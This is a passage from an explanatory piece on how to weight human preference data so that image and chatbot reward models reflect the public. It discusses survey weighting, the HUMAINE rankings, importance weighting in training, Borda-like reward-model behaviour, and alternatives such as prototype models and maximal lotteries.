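How often a person uses image generators is the easiest variable to collect. In the propensity example, suppose 80% of daily users, 59% of occasional users and 41% of people who have never used a generator prefer image A. The unweighted share among the 1,000 volunteers is then 65.6%, almost the same as in the gender example. Weighting by use lowers it to 45%, so asking one question about habits would correct an error that weighting by gender only halved.

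Weighting makes the estimate less precise. Non-users are 80% of the population but only 100 of the volunteers, so the effective sample size drops to about 155 and the margin of error is nearly eight points. A developer couldn't be confident that image B wins. Recruiting a few hundred more non-users would be better than putting so much weight on the 100 who volunteered.

The reference sample doesn't have to be perfect. If 75% of the population had never used a generator, instead of the estimated 80%, and the difference were all occasional users, the weighted result would be off by only about one point. A greater danger is that people who dislike AI images may refuse to take part.

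Election pollsters can weight respondents by their past votes, and a close equivalent for image raters is their past choices between images. A developer could first show every new rater the same 20 pairs, each contrasting one aspect of style, such as glossy and plain skin or saturated and muted color. A reference sample would judge the same pairs, and the developer would weight the volunteers so that their combined answers matched the sample's. This would adjust for the volunteers' tastes directly, so the developer would not have to guess which demographic traits go with them.

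Anchor pairs would correct only the tastes they cover. Party and past vote sum up much of American politics, but taste in images has many dimensions; the method in *Personalize at Test Time*, for example, used 50. Volunteers weighted to match the public on gloss could still differ from it on composition or how they like hands to look. To check for this, the developer could leave a few pairs out of the weighting and see whether the weighted volunteers agree with the reference sample on those.

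The anchor pairs should also come first and stay fixed. Gelman and colleagues could safely weight the Xbox poll by party because players reported their party only once, when they joined, so later debates could not change their answers. A person who has spent an hour with a generator may have come to like its style, and their later answers would mix that acquired taste with the taste they had when they started.

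### HUMAINE, a weighted ranking of chatbots

The research recruitment company Prolific has weighted preference data on a large scale, though for chatbots rather than images. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the company's HUMAINE project, in which 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 language models. Each participant chatted with two unnamed models at once for at least three turns, then picked a winner or declared a tie.

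The researchers recruited similar numbers of comparisons from 22 groups defined by country and age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Their model extends the Bradley-Terry formula. Model $i$'s advantage over model $j$ with a particular rater is

$$\eta = (\theta_i - \theta_j) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}(\Delta u_i - \Delta u_j)$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's general skill, and $\Delta u$ is the sum of three adjustments, for the rater's age group, ethnicity and politics. The probabilities of the outcomes are

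$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{Z}, \quad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{Z}, \quad P(j \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{-\eta}}{Z}, \quad Z = e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu$$

where $\nu$ reflects how readily people declare ties. As in MRP, the model pulls uncertain adjustments toward zero. Post-stratification then replaces a model's skill with a population version,

$$\theta_i^{\text{pop}} = \theta_i + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} \sum_g w_g u_{i,g}$$

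in which $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of the population on its own trait.

Age made the most difference. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnicity and 1.5 for politics. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK it fell from second to tenth. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so some of these differences in rank are noise. But each group had a similar number of comparisons, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the larger differences by age.

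Participants also chose their own topics. If younger and older people asked about different things, some of the age gap may reflect which models are better at which topics.

Petrova and colleagues don't publish an unweighted ranking alongside the weighted one, so their paper doesn't show how much the weights changed. The age weights probably changed little. Suppose a model's age adjustments are +0.3 for the young, 0 for the middle group and −0.3 for the old, and the groups are 30%, 33% and 37% of the population. Compared with counting the three groups equally, weighting lowers the model's skill by 0.021, which lowers its win rate against an equal opponent by about half a percentage point. On a site where 80% of voters are young and 10% are old, the same model's win rate would rise by over five points. By recruiting evenly from each age group, the researchers avoided most of that error before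 they applied any weights. They released the data, so anyone could check this.

The quotas and weights make this panel resemble the US and UK populations in age, ethnicity and politics, but they can't account for people who would never join a research panel. Neither the quotas nor the weights covered gender or education. The model also adds up the effects of age, ethnicity and politics separately, although the researchers' own check of tie rates found that combinations of traits accounted for 7% to 50% of the variation between groups. All three authors work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in the argument that public leaderboards need better samples. The argument is still good, but an independent test would be more convincing.

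HUMAINE covers only text. An image version could use the same formula, but its results might differ a lot. The evidence on taste gives little reason to expect age to predict which portrait people prefer as well as it predicts which chatbot they prefer.

### Which image datasets could developers weight?

Nobody can weight Pick-a-Pic by demographics as it stands, because it identifies users only by anonymous IDs. According to the dataset card by Kirstain and colleagues, it also records the time of each comparison. The time might hint at a user's time zone, but a comparison made at 3 a.m. in London has the same timestamp as one made at 9 p.m. in Chicago. Developers can give every user equal weight to limit the influence of heavy users, but this treats each user as equally typical of the public.

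If the target population is all adults, weighting also cannot correct for Pick-a-Pic's lack of raters who don't use image generators. Every rater in the dataset used one, and even those who were new to image generators were curious enough to try.

The paid datasets have the opposite problem: they include some demographic information but very few people. Wu and colleagues published the number of HPD v2 contractors in each age group. Suppose they also released each contractor's age, and two-thirds of the target population is 35 or older. The seven contractors in that age group would each get a weight of 5.4, and the other 50 a weight of 0.38. The team of 57 would then count as about 15 people, and seven contractors who were probably all in China would represent most of the world's adults.

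Weighting is more practical for Rapidata's votes and PAMELA's ratings, which both include demographic information. Rapidata could rake its votes to match each country's population and publish the rankings with and without the weights. It would have to decide how to handle the many participants who gave no gender. These samples probably need weighting less than the Discord and Pick-a-Pic data do, since the researchers planned whom to recruit or reached people who weren't looking for an image generator.

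A linked reference sample is the most promising way to correct a dataset that records no user traits. The two samples must have something in common that links them. If Kirstain and colleagues kept the Gmail and Discord accounts behind the user IDs, they could invite the original users to answer a few questions and judge some anchor pairs. More than three years later, only some would reply, and users who still care about AI images would be the most likely to. Users agreed to share their interactions with the app, and the invitation would also need to respect that agreement.

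Without the accounts, researchers could still use the images to compare the users with the public, and they wouldn't need to give anyone a demographic weight. A reference sample of the public could judge several thousand of the original Pick-a-Pic pairs, with the original prompts. If the public chose the glossier image much less often than the users did, a developer would know roughly how far the dataset leans toward glossy images, although part of the gap would arise because the users were judging images for their own prompts.

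### Guessing who wrote a prompt

A developer could instead have a language model guess each user's age, gender or country from their prompts. Country would sometimes be easy to guess, since a user who writes in Portuguese and asks for pictures of São Paulo is probably Brazilian. Gender is harder, and even a fairly accurate guess can be nearly useless for weighting.

If a model guesses gender correctly 80% of the time for both men and women in the earlier sample with 85% men, it labels 29% of the sample as women. But 59% of those people are men, because there are so many more men to mislabel. Image A gets 57.6% in the group labeled women and 68.7% in the group labeled men. Weighting the two groups equally gives 63.2%, compared with 65.5% before weighting and 55% when weighting by actual gender, so the guessed labels achieve only about a fifth of the correction.

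If the developer knows how often the guesses are wrong, it can correct for the errors algebraically. But this correction assumes that the errors are unrelated to taste, and the guesses are based on prompts, which reflect taste. A model that associates armored dragons with men will mislabel women who ask for them, and those women may well share the men's liking for dramatic lighting. The "women" cell would then contain mainly women with conventionally feminine requests. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) similarly points out that methods for reducing selection bias in surveys generally assume that the recorded answers are accurate.

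Another objection is privacy, because people put personal matters into prompts, and a file of guesses about their ethnicity, age and nationality could help someone identify them. Eckman, Ma and colleagues warn in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) that even openly collecting and releasing annotators' demographics can raise privacy concerns. Guessing users' demographics without asking is worse, because they can't decline or correct a mistake.

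For a new dataset, an optional form with broad categories would be more accurate and more respectful. The developer could publish the weights and keep the answers private, though weights can also reveal answers. In the gender example, anyone with a weight of 3.33 is a woman.

### The right people and the wrong prompts

Even perfect weighting of raters would not correct the mix of prompts. Suppose everyone has the same taste and prefers the glossier image 80% of the time in fantasy scenes and 40% of the time in everyday scenes. If three-quarters of a dataset's prompts ask for fantasy scenes and the rest for everyday ones, raters will choose the glossier image in 70% of comparisons. If only a quarter of the images that the target population sees are fantasy scenes and the rest are everyday ones, the correct figure is 50%. Reweighting the raters cannot change 70% to 50%, because they all have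 the same taste.

The mix of prompts can also make groups with the same taste appear to differ. Suppose men and women both choose the glossy image 80% of the time for fantasy prompts and 40% of the time for other prompts. If 90% of men's prompts and 40% of women's ask for fantasy, men would choose the glossy image 76% of the time overall and women 56%. Weighting by gender would treat this 20-point gap as a difference in taste, although it comes entirely from the prompts.

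The choice of prompts is a serious problem for Pick-a-Pic, where people judged only images for their own prompts. Kirstain and colleagues present those prompts as a better guide to what people want to generate than ordinary photo captions, and they probably are for current users of image generators. But somebody who will mostly see generated images in advertisements and news feeds may care much more about kitchens and faces than about castles. The training weights keep popular prompts from dominating, but they don't adjust the mix of prompts to match any target.

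To correct both imbalances, a developer would need two targets, one for the people and one for the subjects. If $P_g$ is group $g$'s share of the target population, $Q_t$ is the share of images that should be of type $t$, and $y_{gt}$ is how often group $g$ prefers the glossy image for that type, the quantity to estimate is

$$\sum_g \sum_t P_g \, Q_t \, y_{gt}$$

Language models could sort the existing prompts into types fairly reliably, and this would reveal less about individuals than guessing their gender. Finding $Q_t$ is harder because it depends on where the images will appear. A company that makes book covers would choose different values from one that makes product photographs.

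Weighting also needs some raters in every combination of group and subject. Few older women may have asked Pick-a-Pic for a product photograph, and those who did may be unusual. A new dataset could avoid this by having some raters all judge the same pictures, made from prompts that they didn't write and that were chosen to match the intended mix. These raters wouldn't know what the prompt writer had in mind, but that matters little for judging gloss or color.

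## What happens when weights are used to train a reward model?

A developer who has a weight for each rater can put it directly into the training loss, so that mispredicting some people's choices costs more than mispredicting others'. If comparison $j$ has weight $\omega_j$, and $s_{w,j}$ and $s_{l,j}$ are the scores of its winner and loser, the weighted Bradley-Terry loss is

$$L = \frac{\sum_j \omega_j \left[-\log \sigma(s_{w,j} - s_{l,j})\right]}{\sum_j \omega_j}$$

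In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) divide each rater's weight by the number of comparisons that person made, so that heavy users don't dominate.

When many people judge the same pair, this loss has the same effect as weighting a survey. In the earlier example of 1,000 volunteers, image A's share of the votes falls from 65.5% to 55% after weighting by gender, so the fitted gap between the two images' scores falls from 0.64 to 0.20.

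### One vote per pair

In most image preference datasets, a typical pair has only one vote. The loss for that pair is smallest when the model scores the chosen image as far above the other as possible, whether the weight is 0.59 or 3.33. Weights change the model only where comparisons conflict. If men mostly pick glossy images and women mostly pick plain ones, the weights influence the overall value the model gives to gloss, and the model applies that value to images that nobody has rated.

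The model can avoid this compromise if the groups rated different subjects. If the men wrote prompts about castles and the women about kitchens, the model can learn to favor glossy castles and plain kitchens. This fits both groups' ratings, so the weights hardly change what the model learns, and its scores for castles still reflect the men's taste.

Large weights also make training erratic, because the model learns from small batches of comparisons. In the earlier example with weights based on experience, a daily user of image generators had a weight of 0.05 and a person who had never used one had a weight of 8, so one comparison from a non-user counts as much as 160 from daily users. A batch of 128 comparisons, the size used for PickScore, would contain about 13 from non-users, and those would carry 80% of the weight. The batch would be about as informative as 20 equally weighted comparisons.

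Sana and colleagues divide the loss by the total weight in each batch, which keeps the size of each update steady but doesn't make its direction less noisy. They also mention capping the largest weights. In the same example, lowering the non-users' weight from 8 to 3 would raise the effective sample size from 155 to about 260, but it would put the estimated support for image A at 49% instead of the correct 45%.

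Weighting answers to make a dataset more representative can also conflict with weighting them by reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or down-weighting answers that don't express a real preference. People who have never used an image generator may judge its images less consistently, so their answers could lose weight for reliability even when better representation requires giving them more.

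### How weights can fade

Machine learning researchers call this method importance weighting, and in deep networks it can stop working as training goes on. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs, with weights of up to 256 to 1 in favor of either animal. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network labeled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, networks with very different weights labeled about the same share of test images as dogs.

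The weights faded because the networks could fit every training example. When the gap $g$ between a winner's and a loser's score is large, the Bradley-Terry loss is close to $e^{-g}$. Multiplying it by a weight $\omega$ gives

$$\omega e^{-g} = e^{-(g - \ln \omega)}$$

A weight of 8 therefore has the same effect as making the gap 2.1 points smaller. That matters a lot if typical gaps are around 1, but very little once training has pushed every gap to 50.

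The weights' effect still faded when some labels were wrong. Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels in each class, and the networks memorized the errors. Penalizing large parameters preserved some of the effect, but its size then depended partly on the strength of the penalty. Deleting examples from one class did change the predictions, because a network can't fit examples that aren't in its training data.

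Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a mathematical account of the fading in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), when training stops after a limited number of steps, the benefit of weighting depends on how well the weights balance the training data against the target and how they affect the margin by which the model separates examples.

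Fading is probably a minor concern for a model trained like PickScore. Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore for 4,000 steps on batches of 128. That is 512,000 examples, less than one pass through their 583,747 comparisons. In one of Byrd and Lipton's experiments, a language model's predictions under extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle, though the model is usually trained for only three or four.

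Developers who stop training early also have to decide when to stop. Kirstain and colleagues tested the model every 100 steps on validation choices and kept the most accurate version. A developer who weights the training data needs to weight the validation choices too, because otherwise this step would favor whichever version best predicted the volunteers' choices.

### Tests with text

The closest direct test of the survey approach uses labels for tweets. Eckman and colleagues' method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), computes post-stratification weights and then copies labels from underrepresented annotators instead of changing the loss.

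The simulation was based on 3,000 tweets that real people had labeled for offensive language and hate speech. The simulated population had equal numbers of two types of annotator, one less likely than average to see a tweet as offensive and the other more likely. The difference from the average ranged from 5 to 30 percentage points. A representative dataset had six labels from each type per tweet. One unbalanced dataset had six labels from the less sensitive type and three from the more sensitive type, and another had nine and three. PAIR balanced the smaller of these two datasets by copying each of the three labels from the more sensitive type once.

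The researchers then trained a text classifier on each dataset, using five random seeds. They measured calibration by comparing the predicted probability that a tweet was offensive with the share of annotators who had called it offensive. For offensive language, classifiers trained on unbalanced data were less well calibrated, and the error grew as the difference between the two types increased. Classifiers trained with PAIR had calibration similar to those trained on representative data. F1, a measure of accuracy on yes-or-no predictions, was about the same for all the datasets.

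PAIR didn't help with hate speech when the researchers used all the tweets. Over much of the tested range, the classifiers trained on unbalanced data were better calibrated than the one trained on representative data. PAIR did improve the hate-speech results when the researchers repeated the experiment on the 360 tweets that had divided annotators most evenly. They suspect that the rarity of hate-speech labels, which made up only about 17% of the original labels, hid the benefit in the full set.

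The finding on calibration probably carries over to images. A skewed sample can leave the predicted winner unchanged but make the score gap much too large, as when image A has 65.5% support in the sample instead of 55%. An accuracy test that counts only winners wouldn't detect this error, which would still affect a generator tuned on the scores.

Other parts of the experiment apply less well to image preferences. Every tweet had labels from both types of annotator, so copying could restore the right balance for each tweet. If an image pair has only one vote, there is no vote from the other type to copy. The annotator's type also explained all of the bias in the simulation by design, whereas nobody knows which traits would do that for image preferences. To reproduce the weights of 0.05, 0.36 and 8, a developer would need to include each daily user's comparison once, each occasional user's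 about seven times and each non-user's about 160 times, and a network trained on 160 copies of the same vote may memorize it.

Sana and colleagues tested weights on real people's preferences from PRISM, a dataset in which participants with known demographics scored chatbot answers. They turned the scores into 57,750 comparisons by 1,394 raters. Their method borrows from sortition, the use of lotteries to select members of citizens' assemblies. An algorithm finds groups of 145 raters that roughly match US adults on seven traits, including age, religion and education, and gives each rater a probability of selection. They trained one language model on a single panel drawn this way and another on all the raters, using each rater's selection probability as the weight.

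An AI judge then compared the models' answers using 75 rules that about 1,000 US adults had written and voted on. The weighted model beat the unweighted one in 52.0% of comparisons (confidence interval 50.6% to 53.4%). The model trained on the panel beat the unweighted one in 61.8%.

Sana and colleagues prove that the panel loss, averaged over all possible panels, equals the weighted loss, so better representation alone can't explain the panel's larger gain. One possible reason is that they drew only one panel, which may have been unusually good. Another is that the panel's comparisons were repeated more often in training. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so by my arithmetic the panel's 5,737 comparisons were used about 20 times each and those in the full dataset only twice.

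Training the panel model for fewer steps did not change the ranking, which makes repetition a less likely explanation. Drawing several panels would show how much the ranking depended on which panel was drawn.

The paper concludes that representation should come from collecting the right data instead of correcting skewed data later. But its panel came from existing data, and only 56 of the 145 members were in the US. The experiment compares two ways of using a skewed dataset and doesn't test a better way of collecting data.

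### Learning the weights from a target dataset

Developers can also choose weights without knowing anything about the raters. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (October 2026), Driss, Frick and colleagues, some of whom are Arena staff, learn the weights from a small dataset of trusted comparisons. They train a reward model with the weighted Bradley-Terry loss and calculate how a slightly larger weight on each training example would change the model's loss on the trusted data. Then they adjust the weights and repeat.

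One test used 155,577 comparisons by Arena users and targeted comparisons of answers in science, mathematics and coding as training data. Without weights, the loss on new comparisons of this kind was 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 from guessing. Learned weights lowered it to 0.557. The method also reduced the influence of votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots.

These weights move the model toward a target dataset, not a population. If a few specialists supplied the target comparisons, the model will move toward their judgments. For images, a developer could use votes from a reference sample of adults as the target, which would require no demographic information about the volunteers. The method would then give more weight to the old comparisons that best predict the adults' choices. It has been tested only on text.

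When Driss and colleagues had a fixed number of trusted comparisons, they got the best results by using 250 to learn the weights and adding the rest to the training data. This suggests that a developer should add most of the adults' votes directly to the reward model's training data and use only the remainder to learn weights.

### Weights that favor the majority

Researchers already train on weighted image preferences, but for other purposes. PickScore's weights limit the influence of repeated prompts. *When Preferences Diverge* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses weights on the second version of Pick-a-Pic to reduce the influence of minority preferences.

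Adaptive-DPO gives less weight to a choice if the model keeps predicting the opposite or if its predictions fluctuate during training. Bad labels are a reasonable concern, because flipping 20% of the choices at random lowered the tuned generator's average ImageReward score from 0.16 to 0.00, a loss of about half the gain from tuning.

The researchers count both mistakes and unusual tastes as minority preferences. They showed 25 people two pictures for the prompt "A human girl who used to be a cat, fantasy illustration", and 18 preferred the one the original user had rejected. That user may have had a particular picture in mind rather than made a mistake.

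Giving minority votes less weight can make a skewed sample even less representative. If the public is evenly split between a glossy image and a plain one, but 75% of the volunteers choose the glossy one, votes for the plain image should get more weight. Halving their weight would raise the glossy image's share to 86%.

### One score for people who disagree

Even with perfect weights, the reward model gives each image a single score, although people want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that Bradley-Terry training then ranks the options by a version of Borda count, a voting rule. In their version, an option's score is the average probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another option.

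The result can differ from majority rule. Suppose 55% of people rank three images A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A.

| Image | Support against the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55% against B, 55% against C | 0.55 |
| B | 45% against A, 100% against C | 0.725 |
| C | 45% against A, 0% against B | 0.225 |

A majority prefers image A to B, and a majority prefers A to C, but the reward model scores B highest. Its scores predict that B beats A 63% of the time, when the true figure is 45%. Without C in the dataset, A would have scored highest. The choice of images can therefore change which one scores highest even when the raters represent the public perfectly.

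B may still be the better choice here, since nobody ranks it last. But the developer never chose this voting rule and may not know that the model follows it. The proof also assumes that every pair is equally likely to appear, that the data are unlimited and that the model can give each image any score. In practice, none of these conditions holds exactly, so the Borda count only approximates what a reward model does.

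Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one option. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about grants for poor students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which saves most users a little time but deprives a few of information that matters much more to them. They prove that no method using only such choices can always identify the option with the highest average benefit. Similarly, a wrongly drawn wheelchair in an image might barely bother most viewers but matter a lot to wheelchair users.

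The proposed remedy is to predict a range of scores for each option instead of a single number, so that a wide range can reveal disagreement. A developer could then avoid images that some people would probably dislike strongly. This method requires no information about the raters, but it also doesn't show who disagrees or whether the raters are a fair sample of the public.

### From a narrow majority to nearly all the output

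Tuning a generator can greatly exaggerate a small difference in scores. As Zhang and colleagues set out, the ideal tuned generator produces image $x$ with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original generator's probability, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original. If a glossy and a plain image are otherwise identical and start out equally likely, the odds of getting the glossy one are its odds of winning a vote, raised to the power $1/\beta$. The table shows how often the generator would produce the glossy image.

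| Weighted support for the glossy image | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% |
| 49% | 49% | 40% | 31% |
| 45% | 45% | 12% | 2% |

With a weak penalty, nearly all the output matches the preference of a 55% majority, and small changes in the weights can reverse the result. If 70% of younger adults and 30% of older adults prefer the glossy image, lowering younger adults' share of the total weight from 52.5% to 47.5% lowers overall support for it from 51% to 49%. At a $\beta$ of 0.05, the share of output that is glossy falls from 69% to 31%.

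Picking the best of several images is even more sensitive to small differences in support for glossy images. If half of a generator's images are glossy and a developer keeps the highest-scoring of ten, that image will be glossy 99.9% of the time when support is just above 50%, and 0.1% of the time when it is just below. The weighted estimate from 1,000 volunteers had a margin of error of more than four points, so the developer couldn't tell from it which of these outcomes the public would prefer.

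These are calculations for an ideal case, not measurements of a real generator. Real images differ in many ways at once, and training usually stops before it reaches the optimum, so the actual shift may be smaller. A stronger penalty would keep more variety, but a single penalty can't easily preserve different styles and also remove defects. At a $\beta$ of 1, the output would match the public's split on style, but if 98% of people prefer a normal hand to a malformed one, 2% of the hands would still be malformed.

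### Alternatives to a single score

One alternative, *PAL*, learns a few typical tastes, called prototypes, and describes each user as a blend of them. Its largest gain on images came from partly artificial data, made by adding color filters to Pick-a-Pic images and inventing two groups of users who liked different filters. On this data, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices correctly, compared with 75.4% for a model that learned only one taste.

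The gains on real choices were small or absent. On the first version of Pick-a-Pic, PAL scored 71.1% and PickScore 71.9%. On the part of the second version that didn't overlap with PickScore's training data, PAL scored 70.0% and PickScore 68.0%. But the researchers say that PAL can beat earlier models even with a single prototype, so its ability to represent different tastes may not explain the lead.

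PAL, like *Personalize at Test Time*, needs user IDs and many comparisons from each person, which favors the people who already supply most of the data. Neither method can personalize for a new user until that user has made some choices.

Another option is to build a separate scorer with each community. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes work with organizations of people with vision impairments in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya and little people in the US. Each organization had already chosen 400 photographs that showed how its members wanted to appear. The researchers used descriptions of those photographs to generate new images, and a designated leader from each community rated up to 300 of the generated images. The researchers then trained a scorer for each community.

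On images for new prompts, the scorers' rankings correlated with the leaders' ratings at 0.22, 0.35 and 0.50, in the order listed above, compared with 0.14, 0.02 and 0.17 for HPSv2. The scorers' lead over the best general-purpose metric was smaller and wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When used as filters, the scorers let through 20% to 50% of the images that the leaders had rated as poor, while a general AI model let through nearly all of them.

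A few hundred ratings are cheap to collect, but the community must first agree on how it wants to appear. Each scorer has one effective rater by the measure applied to the large datasets, so members who disagree with their leader have no separate influence on the score. The leaders' authority comes from consulting their communities, not from statistical sampling. A company would still have to decide which community's scorer to use for each image.

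Maximal lotteries, a method from voting theory, replace the single winner with a set of probabilities. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies them to language models. The probabilities are set so that no fixed rival would beat the lottery's pick more than half the time on average. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, each gets a one-third chance. In the Borda example, the lottery always picks A, whether or not C is in the dataset.

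A maximal lottery gives all the probability to an option that beats every other, even if it wins only 55–45. Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose robust lotteries, which protect the group that would do worst. If 70% of one group prefers image A to image B and 70% of another prefers B to A, a robust lottery gives each image a 50% chance, regardless of the groups' sizes. On votes from Arena's language-model leaderboard, the maximal lottery gave all the probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, while a robust lottery that treated speakers of different languages as separate groups divided it among four models.

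Both kinds of lottery need votes among a fixed set of options, so they are better suited to choosing between generators or styles than to scoring new images. The robust version also requires a record of which group each vote came from, and someone has to decide which groups to protect.

None of these methods can represent a taste that is missing from the data. PAL models each new user as a blend of tastes it learned from earlier users, so it is a poor fit for someone whose taste is unlike any of theirs. A robust lottery can't protect a group that cast no votes. The community scorers could reflect the wishes of people the large datasets may have missed, but only because the researchers approached those people's organizations and asked for new ratings.
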